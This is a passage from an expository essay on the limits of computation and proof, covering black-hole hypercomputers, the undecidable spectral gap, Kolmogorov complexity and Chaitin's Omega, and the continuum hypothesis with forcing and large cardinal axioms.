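A program that never halts may keep using more tape, so the computer needs unlimited memory. Infinite time doesn't help without it, because a computer with fixed memory has finitely many configurations and must eventually repeat one if it doesn't halt. A larger ordinary computer could detect the repetition and so can already determine whether the smaller one will halt. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (Borsten and Kim, 2026) cites the Bekenstein bound, which limits how much information a region of a given size and energy can hold. More memory therefore needs more space or more energy. Németi and a colleague have proposed a way around the memory problem, but the philosopher Tim Button raised another difficulty in 2009: a machine that needs unlimited matter and runs forever will malfunction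 with probability one. This is especially serious for a design that treats silence as an answer, because a malfunction could also cause silence.

John Earman and John Norton objected in 1993 that the signal might kill the observer. When an infinite time outside the black hole corresponds to a finite time for the observer inside, the frequency of incoming light rises without limit, and so does the energy of each photon. Etesi and Németi reply that the computer can track when it is sending and compensate in advance. That may work for the computer's own signal, but the computer can't adjust the starlight and other stray radiation that falls into the hole.

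Black holes also lose energy through the faint radiation that Stephen Hawking predicted, so the computer would have only a finite time before the hole evaporated. Borsten and Kim consider two ways to keep the hole in existence. One is to give it a conserved charge that it can't shed, but several conjectures about quantum gravity exclude this. The other is to surround the hole with radiation at its own temperature, so that it absorbs as much as it emits. The computer would then sit in this radiation too. Most of the particles are harmless, but given infinite time the computer will almost surely meet one energetic enough to destroy it. Its expected lifetime grows exponentially with the energy it can withstand, but remains finite.

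Borsten and Kim find a similar limit without black holes. In empty flat space, an observer who accelerates ages less than a computer that coasts between the same two events. But acceleration also makes empty space appear warm, which is known as the Unruh effect. If the observer can survive temperatures up to T, and a time τ passes for the observer, the speed-up factor α satisfies

ln α ≤ πTτ

in units where the constants of nature equal 1. For one second at room temperature, this allows a factor with about 50 trillion digits. Even so, no finite factor solves the halting problem, because some programs that halt run for longer still.

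The bound assumes that the observer has a body. Borsten and Kim mention that a mind made purely of information could travel as a beam of light and experience no time. A superhuman AI might be able to do this. But this would have the same effect as switching itself off while the computer worked, and whenever it returned, the computer would have completed only finitely many steps.

The most serious objection concerns the inner horizon, which the observer has to reach. Before then, the observer can see only a finite part of the computer's run, so the absence of a signal doesn't rule out one later. Other Malament–Hogarth spacetimes have the same weakness. Etesi proved in *Note on a reformulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture* that the event where the observer learns the answer always lies on or beyond a Cauchy horizon, a boundary past which earlier conditions no longer determine what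 happens.

In a real black hole this boundary is probably unstable. *Testing the Kerr hypothesis with orbital frequencies* (2026) describes an effect called mass inflation, in which ingoing and outgoing radiation interact near the inner horizon and their gravity makes the curvature there grow without limit. According to *The Quantum Boundary of Black Hole Interiors* (2026), the collapse that forms a black hole leaves behind enough radiation to start this process, even if nothing falls in afterwards.

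Mass inflation alone may not stop the observer. *The Strong Cosmic Censorship Conjecture* (2025), a survey of the mathematics, explains that spacetime can still be continued through the inner horizon even though its curvature becomes infinite there, so a sufficiently sturdy observer might survive the crossing. Quantum effects make survival less likely, because the energy of quantum fields can diverge at the inner horizon even in a large black hole, where the curvature would otherwise be small. Borsten and Kim also cite a proposed principle of quantum gravity under which anyone who tries to cross burns up.

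Copeland and Shagrir regard all versions of the physical thesis as open empirical hypotheses. That is fair for the thesis as a whole, since physicists have no tested theory of quantum gravity and several of these objections rest on conjectures. The black hole computer looks much less promising, because its defenders must answer every objection.

### Other proposed hypercomputers

*On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (2025) lists the infinities that existing proposals require, including infinite memory, infinitely fast movement and infinitely precise measurement. An accelerating machine needs infinite speed because it takes half a second for its first step, a quarter for its second, and so on, completing infinitely many steps in one second. Its 144th step would have to take less than the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. Physicists expect current theories of space and time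 to fail at that scale. E. B. Davies suggested a machine that repeatedly builds a smaller, faster copy of itself. This seems consistent with Newton's physics but, as Davies acknowledged, not with a world made of atoms.

Analogue hypercomputers need infinite precision. The binary digits of a real number could record whether each program halts, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". If the number were the length of a rod in metres, the 33rd digit would correspond to about the width of an atom. Hava Siegelmann described neural networks that can compute more than Turing machines if the strengths of their connections are exact real numbers of this kind. Nobody could set those strengths precisely enough, and anyone trying would first need to know the uncomputable digits. Ordinary analogue computers work with approximate values and gain no such power.

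Tien Kieu proposed a quantum hypercomputer in a series of papers from 2002 to decide whether any polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, which no algorithm can do for all equations. Kieu's method encodes the equation in the energy of a quantum system and lets the system evolve towards its state of lowest energy, which reveals the answer. The system would need infinitely precise settings. The user would also need a second hypercomputer to determine when the system has reached the right state, because no Turing machine can do this in general.

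Ordinary quantum computers can't compute any function that a Turing machine can't. They can do some tasks, such as factoring large numbers, much faster than conventional computers can with any known method. But a conventional computer can simulate a quantum computer by tracking a number for each of its possible configurations. The count doubles with each added quantum bit, so the simulation may be too slow to be practical, but it can compute the same functions. Quantum computers therefore can't solve the halting problem either.

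### The undecidable spectral gap

Undecidability also arises in the physics of materials. The spectral gap of a quantum system is the difference between its lowest energy and the next lowest. Physicists model a material as a lattice of particles that interact with their neighbours. The model is gapped if the gap stays above a fixed positive value as the lattice grows, and gapless if the energies just above the lowest approach a continuous range. The distinction matters for phase transitions, for example.

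*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) proved that no algorithm can always determine from a description of a model's interactions whether the model is gapped. Cubitt called it the first undecidability result for "a major physics problem that people would really try ...".

The proof encodes the halting problem in a material. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, outline the steps:

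1. Design the interactions so that the state of lowest energy contains a record of a Turing machine's run on a chosen input.
2. Add an energy penalty for either halting or not halting. The two cases then have different lowest energies, but the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/T², where T is the number of steps, and so would vanish in a large lattice.
3. Make the difference large again by having many copies of the run take place in parallel. In two dimensions, a pattern of tiles that never repeats lays out the copies.
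4. Combine the result with one gapped model and one gapless model, so that the energy difference determines which of the two behaviours appears.

In a later version for one-dimensional chains, the chain is gapless if the Turing machine halts and has a gap of at least 1 if it doesn't. An algorithm that could always tell gapped chains from gapless ones would therefore solve the halting problem.

The theorem concerns lattices that grow without limit. For a lattice of any fixed size, the energies come from a finite table of numbers, and a computer can calculate them to any precision. But a model can look gapless at every size examined so far and become gapped at a larger one, and no algorithm can compute the size at which this happens. Copeland and Shagrir therefore count the result against only a "super-bold" thesis, that a Turing machine can answer every question about a physical system, including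 questions about its unlimited future. Simulating the system for any chosen length of time isn't enough to answer those.

Making the material and measuring its gap would not reliably show whether the program halts. Any real sample is finite, so a computer could have calculated its gap, and the measurement would not settle what happens at larger sizes. The interactions would also have to be exactly right. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia show that the one-dimensional construction is delicate. Special markers divide the chain into segments, and an exact cancellation of energies leaves each segment with an energy bonus that shrinks extremely fast as the segment gets longer. Any fixed energy penalty added to each marker, however small, outweighs the bonus for all segments above a certain length. Only programs that halt within that length then affect the gap, and a computer can check for those. It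 is unknown whether the two-dimensional construction is similarly fragile.

Cubitt and colleagues also show that, for any consistent axioms that a machine can list, there is a model of a single material for which the axioms can neither prove nor disprove that it has a gap. For ZFC, for example, one can encode a machine that searches for a contradiction in the axioms. If ZFC is consistent, the corresponding one-dimensional chain is gapped, but ZFC can't prove that it is.

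### Hypercomputers have their own halting problem

If physics allowed a hypercomputer that could tell whether any ordinary program halts, the hypercomputer could compute BB(n) for every n by finding which n-state machines halt and running those until they stop. Asking it whether the 21-state machine halts would settle Goldbach's conjecture.

But the hypercomputer would run a new kind of program, which can check whether an ordinary program halts and use the result in its next step. Turing's diagonal argument applies to these programs too, so none of them can correctly determine, for every program of the new kind, whether it halts. Logicians call this task the relativised halting problem. A more powerful hypercomputer might solve it, but none of that machine's programs could solve the halting problem for all the programs it can run.

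Some questions about ordinary programs would also remain undecidable, such as whether a program halts on every possible input. The first hypercomputer could check any single input, but no program for it could answer this question correctly for every ordinary program.

Etesi and Németi give a simpler argument that covers every design. Any machine we can specify has a finite description, so we could list all such machines. There are too many functions from whole numbers to whole numbers to list, so some would remain uncomputable even if black hole computers worked perfectly.

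## Chaitin's number and the limits of compression

Every finite string of symbols has a program that outputs it, if only one that contains the whole string and prints it. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. K(x) depends on the programming language, but changing languages changes it by at most the length of a translator, because a program written in one language will run in another if a translator precedes it.

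Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each arrived at this idea in the 1960s. Raatikainen (2001), in *Exploring Randomness and The Unknowable*, a review of two books by Chaitin, explains that Kolmogorov wanted to define a random string. Ordinary probability theory doesn't provide a definition, because a fair coin is as likely to produce twenty zeros as any other particular sequence of twenty digits. A long row of zeros differs from a typical sequence in that a short program can print it.

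The digits of pi look much less regular than a row of zeros, but Chaitin (2006), in *The Limits of Reason*, points out that they too contain little information in this sense, because a short program can compute as many of them as one likes. To print the first million binary digits, the program needs only about 20 extra bits to specify where to stop. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no such program, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. Shortening one by more than 10 bits requires a program of at most n − 11 bits, and there are only 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ − 1 of those. Each program outputs at most one string, so fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings can be shortened by more than 10 bits, and fewer than 1 in 10³⁰ by more than 100. Nearly all strings are therefore algorithmically incompressible, meaning that no program much shorter than the string produces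 it.

K does not account for running time, so a string with a tiny program can still be slow to compute. This seems to be true of the patterns generated by a simple rule called Rule 30.

### Why no algorithm computes K

No algorithm can compute K for every string. If one could, a program could go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first one with a complexity of at least a million bits. This program would consist of the algorithm, a few further instructions and the number one million, which takes 20 bits. If the algorithm were 50,000 bits long, a program of little more than 50,000 bits would print a string that no program under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. A longer algorithm leads to the same contradiction if the million is replaced with a large enough number, because doubling the number adds only one bit to the program.

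The argument is modelled on a paradox that Bertrand Russell credited to G. G. Berry, a librarian at Oxford. "The smallest positive integer not definable in under sixty letters" seems to define a number, but the phrase has only 57 letters. One can escape the paradox by objecting that "definable" is vague, but a program's output is precisely defined, so the same reasoning applied to programs becomes a proof.

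An algorithm can still estimate K from above. *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (2008) describes running all programs shorter than the string for longer and longer, while recording the length of the shortest one that has printed it so far. This estimate can only fall, and it eventually reaches the true value. But in general nobody can tell when it has, because a shorter program may still be running, and no algorithm can solve the halting problem.

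### Chaitin's incompleteness theorem

In the early 1970s Chaitin turned Berry's paradox into a theorem about proofs. For every sound formal system with enough arithmetic, there is a constant c such that the system can't prove "K(x) > c" for any particular string x. Yet the statement is true of all but finitely many strings, since only finitely many programs have c bits or fewer.

Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, sketches the proof. It uses a program that searches all the proofs in the system for one showing that a specific string has a complexity greater than c, then prints that string. Only the part of the program that specifies c depends on c, and that part can be very short, so c can be chosen to be larger than the length of the whole program. If the search succeeded, a program shorter than c would print a string whose complexity the system had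 proved to be greater than c. This can't happen in a sound system, so no such proof exists. Consistency is enough, because if the program did print a string, the system could reproduce the run, prove that the string's complexity is at most c, and contradict itself.

*Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) estimates that the constant is at most about 100,000 for most natural choices of system and programming language. Suppose someone tosses a coin a million times and writes down the results. The chance that the string has a complexity of 100,000 or less is below 1 in 2⁸⁹⁹,⁹⁹⁹. The statement that its complexity is higher than 100,000 is therefore almost certainly true, but ZFC can't prove it.

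Chaitin telephoned Gödel in 1974 to describe his new proof. Chaitin (1995) recalls in *The Berry Paradox* that Gödel answered, "It doesn't matter which paradox you use." Gödel was right that the choice doesn't matter for proving that unprovable truths exist. But his method constructs one special statement for each system, which a reader might take for an oddity. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) argues that Chaitin's version makes incompleteness look inevitable, since almost every long string supplies an example of an unprovable truth.

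### The halting probability

Knowing how many of a thousand programs halt is enough to find out which ones do. If 612 halt, one can run all the programs in parallel until 612 have stopped, and the rest will run forever. The count is below 1,024, so it takes only 10 bits to write down, while a separate answer for each program would take 1,000 bits. Chaitin's number, Ω, is based on a similar idea, applied to all programs at once.

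Imagine a computer that reads its program one bit at a time, and toss a coin whenever it asks for another bit. Ω is the probability that the computer eventually halts. A particular program of n bits comes up with probability 1/2ⁿ, so

Ω = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum covers every program p that halts and |p| is its length in bits. The computer stops asking for bits once it has a complete program, so no halting program is the beginning of another. Chaitin gives the example of a toy computer on which only 110, 11100 and 11110 halt. Its Ω is 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/32, or 0.0011 in binary. On a universal computer, meaning one that can run every program, infinitely many programs contribute, and the value of Ω depends on the programming language.

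The first n bits of Ω would settle the halting problem for every program of up to n bits. These bits form a number, Ωₙ, that falls short of Ω by less than 1/2ⁿ. A computer can run all programs in parallel, starting new ones along the way, and add 2^(−|p|) to a running total whenever a program p halts. The total climbs towards Ω and eventually reaches Ωₙ. From then on, less than 1/2ⁿ remains to be added. A program of n bits or fewer would add at least 1/2ⁿ if it halted later, so any that has not halted by then never will.

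A few thousand bits of Ω would therefore settle Goldbach's conjecture and many other problems. The physicist Charles Bennett wrote that Ω contains "an enormous amount of wisdom in a very small space". But Calude, Dinneen and Shu note in *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness* that the time needed to extract the answers from the first n bits grows faster than any computable function of n. Even a superhuman AI somehow given 10,000 bits would have no practical way to use them all.

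The bits of Ω are also incompressible. Given the first n bits, a program could find every halting program of up to n bits, list their outputs and print a string that isn't on the list. That string has a complexity above n, so the first n bits of Ω can't come from a program much shorter than n bits.

A sound formal system can therefore settle only finitely many bits of Ω. Suppose it could prove the values of a thousand scattered bits. A program could recover those by searching the system's proofs, and would need to store only the other bits up to the last of the thousand. This would save almost a thousand bits, minus the fixed number needed to describe the system. If the system settled infinitely many bits, the saving could be made arbitrarily large, which would contradict Ω's incompressibility. This limit applies to a superhuman AI under the same conditions as the limit on busy beaver numbers.

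### Sixty-four bits, or none

Even the first bit can be hard to determine. If the running total is 0.0111 in binary, programs that halt later might raise it to 0.1000, changing all four digits after the point. To be certain of a digit, one needs an upper limit on how much the programs that have not yet halted can add.

Calude and colleagues calculated the first 64 bits of one Ω. They chose a simple computer whose programs consist of 7-bit characters, ran every program of up to 84 bits for as many as 100 instructions, and proved that any program still running after that would never halt. About 3.2 million programs halted. Longer programs also contribute to Ω, so the total from these programs wasn't correct to 84 bits, but they showed that all the longer programs together add less than 1/2⁶⁸ and that carrying could not change the first 64 bits. This Ω begins 0.00000010000001 in binary and is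 about 0.0079, so a program chosen by coin tosses halts on this computer less than 1% of the time. They call the method "essentially non-scalable", because longer programs include ones that are much harder to prove non-halting.

In *A Version of Ω for which ZFC cannot Predict a Single Bit*, Solovay (1999) designed a universal computer for which ZFC can't determine any bit of Ω, assuming every arithmetical statement ZFC proves is true. Roughly, the computer searches for ZFC proofs about the bits of its own Ω. If it found one, it would halt on enough extra inputs to make the proved value wrong. Calude (2002) extended the result in *Chaitin Ω numbers, Solovay machines, and Gödel incompleteness*, showing that every Ω is also the halting probability of some universal computer for which ZFC can determine only the 1s before the first 0.

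The Ω with 64 known bits begins with a 0, so it too is the halting probability of a second computer for which ZFC can't determine even the first bit. These results are compatible because ZFC can't prove that the two computers have the same halting probability. A formal system can therefore prove facts about a number under one description that it can't prove under another.

### Scientific theories as compressed data

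Chaitin compares a scientific theory to a program that outputs the observations, and holds that "comprehension is compression". The idea goes back to a 1686 essay by the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who argued that a theory must be simpler than the data it explains. Otherwise even data that follow no law would have a theory, since one could always use a theory as long as the data.

If theories are programs, no knower has a general method for proving that its theory is the shortest. Such a proof would have to show that K is at least the length of the theory, and for any given axioms Chaitin's theorem rules this out above the constant c. For very short programs, a proof is sometimes possible. Calude and colleagues determined which programs of up to 84 bits halt on their computer, so one can find the shortest program on that computer for any string that has a program of at most 84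 bits.

Proving that a theory is not the shortest is much easier, because a single shorter program is enough. Someone given a million digits of pi without an explanation might well think they were random, but a short program that printed them would show that they weren't. A superhuman AI might find similarly short programs for data that look random to humans, and humans could check those programs by running them. Chaitin's theorem would usually stop the AI from proving that it had found the shortest theory, but the theorem doesn't imply that human theories are already close to the shortest.

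The Bactra Review's *The Computational Beauty of Nature* objects that Chaitin, in comparing theories to programs, accepts too narrow a range of descriptions. A program has to reproduce every digit of the data, including measurement errors, but scientists usually want less from a theory. For a million coin tosses, a good theory is that the tosses are independent and heads has a probability of one half, although it predicts none of the individual results.

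### Facts "true for no reason"

Leibniz also held that every truth has a reason. Chaitin believes that Ω refutes this. No principles simpler than the bits of Ω imply all of the bits, so infinitely many bits are mathematical facts that are "true for no reason", provable only by assuming them as axioms. Chaitin recommends that mathematicians be more willing to adopt new axioms based on evidence, as physicists adopt new laws.

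Raatikainen replies that there is a reason for each bit of Ω, which is that certain programs halt and others don't. On Chaitin's toy computer, for example, the third bit is 1 because the program 110 halts. The reasons are of the same kind on a universal computer, and Chaitin is right that they can't all be condensed into a short explanation. But "true for no reason" suggests something much stronger.

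The logician Torkel Franzén objected that the phrase has no clear meaning, as Koskensilta (2006) reports in *interpretation of Chaitin's work*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. Koskensilta suggests it might mean that a fact can't be proved from any principles mathematicians will come to accept, but adds that Chaitin's work doesn't show that such facts exist. Raatikainen (2006), in a reply under the same title, notes that the value of every bit of Ω is provable in some system of axioms, as is the value of every busy beaver number. Chaitin's theorem limits only what each individual system can prove.

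Chaitin has also said that ten pounds of axioms can't yield a twenty-pound theorem. This is false if the weight of a theorem is its Kolmogorov complexity. ZFC proves that n = n for every whole number n, and when n has a billion random digits, this theorem is far more complex than the axioms. According to Salehi (2023), in *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability*, Chaitin retreated in 1992 to the narrower claim that axioms can't prove that a specific object is substantially more complex than they are. Salehi observes that this only restates Chaitin's incompleteness theorem. Porter (2021), in *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, tries to vindicate Chaitin's interpretation, but Salehi says the result is much weaker than the original principle.

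The complexity of a system's axioms does not measure its power either. A long list of axioms of the form n < n + 1, for various random numbers n, is very complex but proves less than the single axiom that x < x + 1 for every x. Raatikainen shows that the constant in Chaitin's theorem depends heavily on how one codes programs as numbers. With a contrived coding, the constant is zero both for a very weak system of arithmetic and for ZFC. A superhuman AI would therefore gain nothing just by adopting longer axioms.

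Even complete knowledge of Ω would leave some simple questions open. In *Algorithmic Information Theory and Undecidability*, Raatikainen (2000) considers adding to Peano arithmetic every true statement that a particular program never halts. No machine could list these axioms, but together they would settle every bit of Ω. They would still not prove a fairly simple statement about finite sets that Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington published in 1977. ZFC does prove it, although ZFC settles only finitely many bits of Ω.

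## The continuum hypothesis and the search for new axioms

The continuum hypothesis is a statement about infinite sets that ZFC can neither prove nor refute. Mathematicians disagree about whether it has a definite truth value, whereas a program either halts or runs forever, even if no accepted axiom determines which.

### Sizes of infinity

Two sets have the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. The whole numbers and the even numbers have the same size because each whole number n pairs with 2n. A set is countable if its members fit on a list, which may be infinite.

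Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that the real numbers, which include fractions and unending decimals such as pi, are uncountable, meaning that no list, even an infinite one, can contain them all. His later diagonal argument is simpler and has the same form as Turing's proof about halting. Given any list of infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, one can define a new sequence that differs from the first sequence in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on. The new sequence isn't on the list, so no list contains every such sequence. There are exactly as many of these sequences as real numbers, so the real numbers are uncountable too.

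Mathematicians write ℵ₀ for the size of the set of whole numbers, ℵ₁ for the next larger size, ℵ₂ for the one after that, and so on. The set of real numbers, or continuum, has size 2^ℵ₀, because there are as many real numbers as infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, with two possible digits at each of ℵ₀ places. Cantor's continuum hypothesis is that 2^ℵ₀ = ℵ₁, which means that every infinite set of real numbers is either countable or as large as the whole continuum. David Hilbert put it first on his list of open problems in 1900.

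### Gödel's constructible universe

Gödel proved in 1938 that ZFC can't refute the hypothesis. He described a collection of sets called the constructible universe, or L, which starts with nothing and grows in stages. Each stage adds the sets that a formula can define from the sets already present. After infinitely many stages, the next one starts from everything so far, and the process continues without end. The full universe of sets also grows in stages, but each new stage contains every subset of the one before, including any that L leaves out because no formula defines them.

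All the axioms of ZFC hold in L, and so does the continuum hypothesis. Gödel showed that every set of whole numbers in L appears at a stage with only countably many stages before it. There are ℵ₁ such stages, and each contains only countably many sets, because there are countably many formulas and countably many earlier sets to use in them. So L contains at most ℵ₁ sets of whole numbers. A set of whole numbers amounts to a sequence of 0s and 1s, with a 1 for each number in the set, so L has only ℵ₁ real numbers.

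If ZFC refuted the continuum hypothesis, the refutation would also apply in L, where the hypothesis is true. ZFC would then be inconsistent.

### Cohen's forcing

To show that ZFC can't prove the hypothesis either, Paul Cohen needed a model of ZFC (a collection of sets that satisfies its axioms) with more than ℵ₁ real numbers. In 1963 he introduced a method called forcing, whose main idea is to add new real numbers to an existing model. Forcing is hard to teach, and Chow (2007), in *A beginner's guide to forcing*, calls explaining it "an open exposition problem".

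The construction starts with a countable model of ZFC, called M. M is countable, but some of its sets are uncountable within M because M doesn't contain the lists that would enumerate them. ZFC can't prove that such a model exists. But any proof uses only finitely many axioms, so it is enough that ZFC can prove that every finite selection of its axioms has a countable model.

Cohen added ℵ₂ new sequences of 0s and 1s to M, where ℵ₂ means ℵ₂ as defined in M. He built them from conditions, each of which fixes finitely many digits of finitely many new sequences. The new sequences must meet many requirements, for example that the first one differs from a particular sequence r in M, or that two of them differ from each other. Any condition can be extended to make the first sequence differ from r, because it leaves infinitely many of that sequence's digits free and one of them can be set to disagree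 with r. M contains only countably many requirements of this kind, so one can go through them in order, extending the condition to meet each one. The result, G, specifies all the new sequences completely.

The new model, M[G], contains everything that can be built from M and G. Some condition in G guarantees each statement true in M[G], and someone working inside M can determine which conditions guarantee which statements. Cohen used this to prove that M[G] satisfies ZFC. He also had to check that M's ℵ₂ is still ℵ₂ in M[G], since M[G] might contain a new list that pairs it with a smaller set. It doesn't, because any collection of mutually contradictory conditions is countable, which leaves too few possible entries for such a list to cover ℵ₂. M[G] therefore has at least ℵ₂ real numbers, and the continuum hypothesis is false in it.

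Set theorists have since used forcing to give the continuum many other sizes, including ℵ₁₅₅. An older theorem of Julius König rules out some sizes, such as ℵ_ω, the first size larger than all of ℵ₀, ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on. Forcing can also make the hypothesis true again by adding a list of length ℵ₁ that contains every real number. In *Is the dream solution of the continuum hypothesis attainable?*, Hamkins (2012) compares the hypothesis to a light switch that set theorists can turn on and off by moving to ever larger models.

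### Large cardinals settle other questions

Gödel thought the independence of the hypothesis would show only that ZFC is incomplete. In 1947 he predicted that mathematicians would find new axioms that "make it possible to disprove Cantor's conjecture". His main candidates were large cardinal axioms, which assert that extremely large infinite sets exist. An inaccessible cardinal, for example, is too large to reach by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. These axioms imply that ZFC is consistent, so by Gödel's second theorem ZFC can't prove them.

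Large cardinal axioms have been very successful on other questions. Sufficiently strong ones imply, for instance, that every projective set of real numbers has a well-defined length or area, which ZFC can't settle. Projective sets are those obtained from simple sets by repeatedly projecting them onto fewer dimensions and taking complements. One could settle the continuum hypothesis by adopting the axiom that every set is in L, but Dana Scott proved that this excludes measurable cardinals, which are fairly modest by the standards of later large cardinals. Most set theorists would rather have the large cardinals than this axiom.

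ZFC proves a restricted version of the continuum hypothesis, that no closed set of real numbers has a size between ℵ₀ and the continuum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis* explains that large cardinal axioms extend this result to a very wide class of definable sets. This is weak evidence for the full hypothesis because, as Donald Martin pointed out, the proofs rely on a property of those sets that many other sets lack.

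Azriel Levy and Robert Solovay showed in 1967 why standard large cardinal axioms can't settle the continuum hypothesis. If the set of forcing conditions is much smaller than a large cardinal, forcing leaves the cardinal's special properties intact. Forcing with such a small set can make the continuum hypothesis true or false. So if a standard large cardinal axiom is consistent with ZFC, it is consistent with both the hypothesis and its negation.

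### Forcing axioms and a continuum of size ℵ₂

Cohen could satisfy M's requirements one by one because there were only countably many. Under a forcing axiom, the full universe already contains an object satisfying any ℵ₁ requirements from a forcing construction in some broad class. The idea is that if a set could exist, meaning that well-behaved forcing would add it, then something very like it already does.

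Even the weakest of the standard forcing axioms refutes the continuum hypothesis. If there were only ℵ₁ real numbers, there would be only ℵ₁ requirements of the form "differ from this real number". The axiom implies that some real number meets all of them. That number would differ from every real number, including itself, which is impossible.

In the 1980s, Matthew Foreman, Menachem Magidor and Saharon Shelah found the strongest possible version of Martin's axiom, called Martin's Maximum. It covers every type of forcing for which such an axiom could be consistent, and it implies that the continuum has size exactly ℵ₂. They proved that it is consistent if the existence of a certain large cardinal is consistent.

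Supporters argue that forcing axioms give a more orderly picture. For example, Martin's Maximum implies that any two sets of real numbers can be matched member for member in the same order if both have no first or last member and exactly ℵ₁ members in every interval. The continuum hypothesis implies that some pairs of such sets can't be matched, although forcing can add a match for any given pair. Asperó and Schindler (2019), in *Martin's Maximum++ implies Woodin's Axiom (*)*, say the hypothesis is often regarded as minimalistic for this reason.

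Asperó and Schindler proved that Martin's Maximum++, a slightly stronger form of Martin's Maximum, implies W. Hugh Woodin's axiom (∗), pronounced "star". Their proof appeared in final form in 2021. The two axioms come from different constructions and had seemed unrelated. Axiom (∗) implies, roughly, that any statement of a certain form about sets of size up to ℵ₁ is true if it is consistent in a strong sense. Both axioms make the continuum ℵ₂, but nobody had known whether they were compatible. *Strong forcing axioms and the continuum problem* (Viale, 2023) presents the result as joining a geometric approach to an algebraic one.

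This agreement makes the axioms more convincing, but less than agreement between unrelated ideas would. Magidor noted that the same intuition, that the universe of sets is rich, motivates both. Someone who doesn't share that intuition has little reason to accept either.

### Woodin changes sides

Around 2000, Woodin made what was then the strongest case against the continuum hypothesis. If large cardinals exist, forcing can't change the truth of any statement about projective sets. Woodin looked for axioms that would provide the same stability for statements about sets of size up to ℵ₁, which is where the continuum hypothesis first arises. He showed that, if an unproved conjecture about a logic he had devised is true, such axioms exist and all of them imply that the hypothesis is false.

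In 2009, however, Peter Koellner and Woodin proved that if one such axiom exists, there are others that conflict with it on further questions. Stability alone therefore doesn't determine a single theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a parallel case for the continuum hypothesis.

Woodin now argues for the continuum hypothesis. His programme aims to construct Ultimate L, a universe of sets as orderly as Gödel's L that can also contain even the largest large cardinals. If it succeeds, the axiom that every set belongs to Ultimate L would imply the continuum hypothesis without ruling out those cardinals, as the corresponding axiom for L does. The construction is unfinished and depends on conjectures about how much of the universe of sets is definable.

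One of these concerns HOD, the collection of sets that can be defined by a formula using only ordinals (the numbers that index the stages of the universe). The members of these sets, their members and so on must also be definable in this way. Woodin proved that if there is an extendible cardinal, a very large cardinal, then HOD is either very close to the full universe or very far from it. His HOD Conjecture is that ZFC and an extendible cardinal together imply that it is close. A weak form of the conjecture that Ultimate L exists implies a weak form of the HOD Conjecture, so refuting that weak form of the HOD Conjecture would be a serious setback for the programme.

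### Exacting cardinals

Exacting cardinals, introduced in *Large cardinals, structural reflection, and the HOD Conjecture* (Aguilera, Bagaria and Lücke, 2024), may provide a counterexample. Many large cardinal axioms assert that a map exists from one collection of sets to another that moves some sets but preserves the truth of every statement about them. In 1968 William Reinhardt proposed such a map from the whole universe to itself, and Kenneth Kunen soon proved that the axiom of choice rules it out. Kunen's proof doesn't apply to exacting cardinals because their map is defined on only part of the collection it maps into.

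Exacting cardinals are consistent with ZFC if certain older, very strong large cardinals are. Unlike all traditional large cardinals, they are incompatible with every set being in HOD. If an exacting cardinal can exist above an extendible one, HOD can be far from the universe, and the HOD Conjecture and the Ultimate L Conjecture are both false. *Large cardinals beyond HOD* (2025) notes that an exacting cardinal below an extendible one would not refute the HOD Conjecture.

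Nobody has shown that the harmful combination is consistent without much more doubtful assumptions. Lücke and Poveda still list this as an open question in *The effects of forcing on exacting and ultraexacting cardinals* (2026). The known derivation assumes that certain cardinals that contradict the axiom of choice are consistent with the other axioms. The January 2026 preprint *Inconsistency of Reinhardt cardinals with ZF* argues that nearly all such cardinals are inconsistent with those axioms too. If this is right, the derivation fails, though the combination might still be consistent. Eight months after the preprint, Lücke and Poveda still treated these cardinals as possibly consistent.

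Disproving the Ultimate L Conjecture would remove Woodin's present argument for the continuum hypothesis, but would not show that the hypothesis is false. Exacting cardinals do not settle the hypothesis themselves. Lücke and Poveda show that small forcing preserves these cardinals, so one can use forcing to make the hypothesis true or false without destroying them.

### Whether there is an answer to find

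Realists such as Gödel hold that the continuum hypothesis is either true or false, and that the independence proofs show only that our axioms are too weak to settle it. Even if they are right, the answer may be hard to recognise. Mathematicians might accept a new axiom because it seems right in itself, or because it explains known results and solves other problems. Many people accept the axiom of choice partly for the second reason.

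Realists also argue that the question has a definite answer. Ernst Zermelo considered axioms that refer to every subset of a set, not only those that a formula defines. Any two universes that satisfy these axioms have the same structure up to the height of the shorter one. The continuum hypothesis concerns sets near the bottom, so it has the same truth value in both. Daniel Isaacson and Donald Martin have each defended the definiteness of the hypothesis in this way, though neither says whether it is true. Pluralists can reply that the argument assumes "every subset" has a single meaning, which they doubt.

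Joel David Hamkins is a pluralist who holds that there are many equally real universes of sets. On this multiverse view, set theorists can already answer the continuum problem, because they know where the hypothesis holds and how to move between universes where it is true and universes where it is false. He argues that no new axiom could both seem obviously true and settle the question, because set theorists know universes of both kinds too well. To them, such an axiom would be like a principle implying that only Brooklyn exists, when they had already visited Manhattan.

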